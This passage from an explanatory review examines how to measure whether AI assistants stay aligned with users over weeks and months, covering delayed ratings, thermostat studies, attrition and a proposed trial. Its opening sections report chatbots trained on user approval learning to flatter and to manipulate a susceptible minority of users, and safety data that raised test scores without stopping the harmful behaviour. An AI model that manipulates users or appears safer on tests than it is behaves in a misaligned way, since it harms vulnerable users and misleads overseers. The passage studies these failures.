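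User feedback omits some people entirely, including those who gave up on the product and those who are affected by it but don't use it, such as patients described in a doctor's AI-written notes. Even a perfectly representative sample would not prevent the behaviour in the 2% experiment, because that chatbot pleased the majority and the susceptible minority in different ways.

### Safeguards

Meta's results support keeping the weight on approval low, but this only limits the damage. Even at a weight of 0.1, replies containing "bye" nearly tripled. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. In the invented example, requiring at least 0.7 on the main reward would rule out the flattering answer whatever the weight on ratings. Han and colleagues haven't tested this proposal, and it would work only if the main reward gives flattering replies low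 scores.

Filters can also limit what a model learns from feedback. Jin and colleagues' quality filter made a large difference, and Kongsilp's improved system for reading feedback mistook far fewer polite complaints for approval. Attempts to prevent manipulation have been less successful. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.

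Separate tests before release are worthwhile, and Cursor runs them on every new version. But they catch only the faults they check for, as OpenAI discovered. To find targeted manipulation, testers also need conversations with the kinds of users who appeared in the model's training data.

Later ratings might catch advice that pleased someone at first but turned out badly. OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and the BITE study collected delayed ratings. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the product, can be much harder to predict from individual replies. People may also keep using a chatbot because it flatters them.

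## Measuring alignment over weeks and months

A laboratory session usually ends before anyone has acted on the system's output. A traveller who tries a trip-planning assistant for an hour can judge whether the itinerary looks sensible, but not whether a 40-minute connection is long enough. They may also enjoy the assistant because it is new, and that enjoyment can fade. Over several months, their preferences may change while the assistant keeps following a correction that no longer suits them. If it plans every trip, they may also lose the ability to spot a bad plan.

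Researchers learn only a little more about long-term alignment by adding a second session to a study. Ratings of DoubleAgents improved from one day to the next, but that is weak evidence of how users would rate it in the second month.

### Asking again after the email arrives

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer twice, the second time after something related seems to have happened. It works as follows:

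1. A language model sorts each conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini into one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, or into "other".
2. If the conversation fits a topic, a pop-up asks the person to rate the answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harm.
3. When the person later opens an email in Gmail, the same model sorts the email by topic.
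4. If the topics match, BITE measures how many words the email and the conversation share.
5. If they share enough, BITE shows the original question and answer. It asks whether the conversation influenced the person's decision and whether they would now rate it differently.

The measure in the fourth step is the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where A is the set of different words in the email and B the set in the conversation. BITE asks for a second rating when J is above 0.5. That is a demanding threshold. Suppose a conversation about hotels uses 300 different words and the booking confirmation uses 100. Even if the conversation contains every word in the email, J is only 100/300, or 0.33, and BITE does not ask. The method will mostly find emails that are about as long as the conversation and reuse much of its wording.

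The topic model also makes mistakes: it identified the right topic for only 77% of 200 sample conversations. An email may suggest that the person acted, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not prove this, or that the chatbot's answer was the reason.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Of the 182, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

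| Rating | Changed | Went up | Went down | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harm | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Interviews help to explain the changes. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Checking an answer could also raise its rating. Another participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, read several papers, and then rated the answer as more relevant and accurate than before.

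### What eight people can show

Only the fall in trust is statistically significant, and that result is fragile because the researchers ran five tests and report no correction for multiple comparisons. A common correction would require p to be below 0.01.

All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but p was still 0.068. This test's usual approximation gives that value when four people's ratings all fall, so the researchers probably compared each person's average ratings, not the 71 conversations. This is the right choice, but the p-value also suggests that only about half of the participants ever changed a clarity rating.

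The study had no control group, so the cause of the changes is uncertain. People may have learned something in the meantime, forgotten what they liked about the answer, or had second thoughts because a pop-up prompted them to. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them. The researchers could separate these explanations by asking some people again at a random moment, with no related email. If trust fell just as much, the events behind the emails would not be the reason.

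The researchers caution that most participants were frequent chatbot users and that two weeks is too short to see the results of career or financial decisions. They also note that the study did not measure how the advice turned out, so a lower rating could reflect better judgement, different expectations or hindsight.

The study provides evidence that people's later ratings can differ from their first ones in ordinary use, and that software can collect both. It does not reliably estimate how often ratings change. BITE leaves the chatbot unchanged, so the results concern people's judgements of answers, not whether a correction lasted.

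### Months with a learning thermostat

Some of the best accounts of corrections that accumulate over months come from an older and simpler system, the Nest thermostat, which builds a schedule from the adjustments people make. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American homes with a Nest, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. Each adjustment was in effect a correction, but people had no convenient way to set its scope.

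A study that ended in February 2012 would have counted one Nest thermostat owner as satisfied, but by August he was thinking of removing it. He had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter when she visited, and the thermostat then treated this as part of his routine. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said.

Another man deleted temporary changes that had ended up in his schedule. The thermostat then stopped learning, and he had to enter every setting himself. He never found out why but suspected it was his own fault. The deletions may not have been the cause, but researchers who checked the schedule right after he made them would have recorded a successful correction.

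Most participants paid less attention to the schedule once they had settled into it. One woman's thermostat stopped detecting when the house was empty, and she noticed only after several days, during the hottest week. When people make few corrections late in a study, the system may be working well, or they may have stopped checking it.

Yang and Newman suggest that the thermostat learn from every adjustment except those people mark as exceptions. They concede that people may not know at the time that an adjustment is an exception. A later prompt might work better ("You turned the heating down last week. Is this the new normal?"), although it would give people one more question to answer.

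The sample was mostly affluent and technically skilled, and 18 of the 19 main users were men. Only the two men described here gave interviews six months apart. Their interviews are good evidence that such problems occur, but not of how common the problems are.

Many participants could not tell whether the thermostat saved energy, but a meter can measure this. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports on a pilot with the same product in Washington State from 2013 to 2015. The pilot found significant savings in the average home but wide variation between homes. After installing the thermostat, some people raised their temperature settings and others lowered them. Measurements like these show whether a system delivers what people bought it for, which users often can't judge. Interviews can explain why it failed in a particular home.

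### Does the novelty wear off?

In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) followed 12 computer science researchers through ten sessions over three weeks. In each session, participants used a seven-step GPT-4 workflow, whose prompts they could edit, to write an opening tweet to interest the public in a technical topic. On average, they felt that they understood the workflow after about four sessions. Their ratings of its usefulness then rose from 5.47 to 6.32 out of 7.

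The ability to edit prompts may be part of the reason. Participants' rating of this feature rose from 5.07 to 5.87, while their ratings of the seven steps stayed about the same. They edited 89 of 720 prompts, for example to keep the system on topic or to get more options. In the third week, the researchers added an option that gave the model each person's earlier tweets as examples of their style. Nine of the 12 participants liked it, but the average rating of the whole system barely changed, from 6.03 to 6.06.

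The study had no control group, and participants judged the quality of their own tweets, so practice could explain much of the improvement. The way the researchers divided the sessions may also have exaggerated it. One participant, whose topics did not suit the system, never felt familiar with it. Long and colleagues counted all ten of this person's sessions as "before familiarization", so the poor fit could lower the average before familiarization but not the average after it.

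They also paid people to come back. People who are free to ignore a control may stop using it even though it works. *Steering While It Speaks* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) reports a four-week study of a spoken morning briefing, with the system's builder as the only participant. Two buttons made the rest of the briefing more general or more concrete. They were available during playback in the first and third weeks, and only at the end in the second and fourth. The system correctly registered all nine presses, but the builder steered 5 of 7 briefings in the first week, 1 of 6 in the second and none of the 5 in the third. The fourth week had only one briefing.

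Novelty is one possible reason, but the app's display changed after the first week, and the author was travelling for most of the fourth. The author also noted that the briefing was sometimes fine as it was, and that the small buttons were sometimes too much effort to use while walking or exercising. Only the second of these is a reason to change the design, by improving the control, but both look the same in a usage log. A study could tell them apart by occasionally asking people why they did not steer.

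The measure of success also left almost no room for steering to improve the score, because the author judged that 16 of 18 briefings had "landed". Each change applied to only one day's briefing, so the study tracked the use of a control rather than the effect of a lasting correction.

*Working Through Representation* (2026) reports on a longer study of seven experienced users of AI agents. All seven stayed for the full three months and created 43 shared workspaces for themselves and their agents. The researchers paid for participants' agent subscriptions and changed the prototype in response to their feedback. Because the study had only seven participants and the system kept changing, it can't establish whether any particular correction kept working.

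Changes in effort are hard to interpret as well. In a two-week trial of a companion chatbot, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) found that average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while people's opening messages became about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly 36% shorter by day 14. Perhaps people needed to explain less as they got used to the chatbot, or had stopped trying to explain difficult things.

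### When unhappy users leave

Long studies lose participants, and this can make a system appear to improve. Suppose 60 people rate an assistant 6 out of 7 and 40 rate it 2. The mean is

$$\frac{60 \times 6 + 40 \times 2}{100} = 4.4$$

If the 40 unhappy people leave, the mean of the remaining ratings is 6.0, though nobody has changed their mind. The researchers can't recover the missing ratings, but they can calculate the lowest and highest values the true mean could have. It is 4.0 if everyone who left would now rate the assistant 1, and 6.4 if they would all rate the assistant 7.

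Random assignment does not remove the problem when people leave one group more often than another. Suppose a second group starts with the same ratings but gets a slightly better assistant. Of its 40 unhappy people, 20 now rate the assistant 3 instead of 2 and stay. The mean among those who remain is 5.25, compared with 6.0 in the first group, so the better assistant looks worse because more of its unhappy users stayed. If the researchers also collect ratings from the people who left, and those people still rate the assistant 2, the mean is 4.6 in the second group and 4.4 in the first.

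A control group is still essential. In a much larger trial, reported in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with some participants, received a summary of a questionnaire about others, and had no personal information about the rest. People's impressions of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and their sense of closeness to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Without the third group, the researchers could easily have attributed these effects to the memory feature.

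The researchers excluded anyone who missed a daily session, so the 4,960 conversations come to exactly five per person and the results describe only people who finished. Five days is also too short to find out whether a stored memory has become outdated.

### Outdated wants and fading skills

People's preferences can change without their telling the system. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether language models can detect such changes, using 360 simulated users with six months of conversation each. For example, a user who once asked for Socratic questioning might want a different kind of answer after a life event, but never withdraw the original request. Each of the benchmark's 4,245 questions has five possible answers, including one that fits the user's old preference. A model that chooses that answer has failed to account for the change.

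The researchers know the right answer because they wrote the changes into the simulation. With a real person, an assistant might quietly drop an instruction because it wrongly guesses that the person's life has changed. Even when the guess is right, the person may resent the assistant for acting on it without asking. Asking first seems safer, and a long study could measure how often people confirm such guesses.

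Measuring loss of skill requires a different test, in which people do the task without the assistant at the beginning and end. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people who rely on satellite navigation can lose some of their ability to find their own way. It also lists established questionnaires on mental effort, confidence, dependence and well-being. These are useful for tracking how people feel, but someone's confidence can stay high while their skill declines.

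Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of gathering long-term data. Controlled trials can identify causes, but people drop out and may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Records of everyday use show more natural behaviour, but companies hold most of them, and many other things change in people's lives over the same period. Simulated users are cheap and can't be harmed, but their behaviour becomes less realistic over long periods.

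Long studies also face practical obstacles. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions recruitment, frequent check-ins that burden participants, and the need for software that keeps working through months of bugs and updates. Updates are especially awkward for a study of corrections, because a saved rule may stop working or become unnecessary if the developer replaces the model partway through. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the same model throughout, but by the time they publish, most people may be using a newer one.

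### A study that could answer the question

The central question is whether letting people correct an assistant makes it behave better for them, by their own later judgement. A 12-week trial could test this with an assistant that plans trips and drafts everyday emails. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups:

| Group | What people get |
|---|---|
| Working controls | A page where they can save, edit and delete corrections, which the model receives |
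| Inactive controls | The same page, but the model never receives the corrections |
| No controls | The original assistant |
| Better defaults | No page, but developers keep improving the assistant's standard behaviour |

The trial includes inactive controls because even a slider that did nothing slightly raised people's satisfaction with their social media feeds. These controls involve deception, so the researchers should use them only for harmless preferences such as tone or length, and explain them afterwards. A rule such as "never book without asking me" must work in every group. Some people will notice that their corrections have no effect, so the researchers should ask everyone at the end which version they think they had.

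The fourth group allows a fair comparison between user controls and the developer's alternative, which is to improve the defaults for everyone. If people with working controls spend five minutes a week on corrections, people in the fourth group would spend the same time rating sample answers, and developers would use those ratings to improve the defaults. Developers should also spend the same number of hours on each approach. Otherwise the trial would mainly show that a system improves when people put more work into it.

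To measure behaviour, the researchers would collect 20 ordinary requests from each participant at the start. Nobody would use these requests to make corrections or improve the defaults. In weeks 1, 6 and 12, the researchers would run them through the participant's current assistant and the original one. The participant would then choose between each pair of answers without knowing which assistant produced which. Judging both answers in one sitting guards against criteria drift. A few new requests in week 12 would cover needs that have arisen since the start.

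Suppose the answers with corrections win 65% of comparisons in week 1 but only 52% in week 12. The researchers would then check whether the later answers still follow the corrections. If they do, the user's preferences have probably changed, and the old rules need to be reviewed with the user. If they don't, the system has stopped applying the corrections properly, and the software needs to be repaired.

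Participants should also rate some real answers twice, once immediately and once later, because choosing between two itineraries is different from using one. Researchers would request the second rating after a related event, such as the end of the trip, for half of these answers and at a random time for the other half. This would provide the comparison that BITE lacked. In the last week, people with working controls would see each saved correction with an example of its effect and decide whether to keep it. Everyone would also plan one trip unaided at the start and another at the end, to check for loss of skill.

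The researchers should keep contacting people who stop using the assistant and count them in the group they were assigned to. A short paid survey would probably reach more of them than another request to log in.

Such a trial would be expensive. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group, to have at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Four groups of that size would need 1,520 people, or 1,900 at the start if a fifth can't be reached by the end. A university team could leave out the group without controls. It then couldn't estimate the placebo effect, but it could still compare working controls with inactive ones and with better defaults.

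The controls are least likely to show an advantage in the last of these comparisons. If most people want shorter emails, a developer can change the default once so that they no longer have to correct it. That change would not help someone who needs long, detailed emails. The researchers should therefore record people's preferences before the trial and compare the groups separately for people with unusual preferences, who probably have the most to gain from their own controls.
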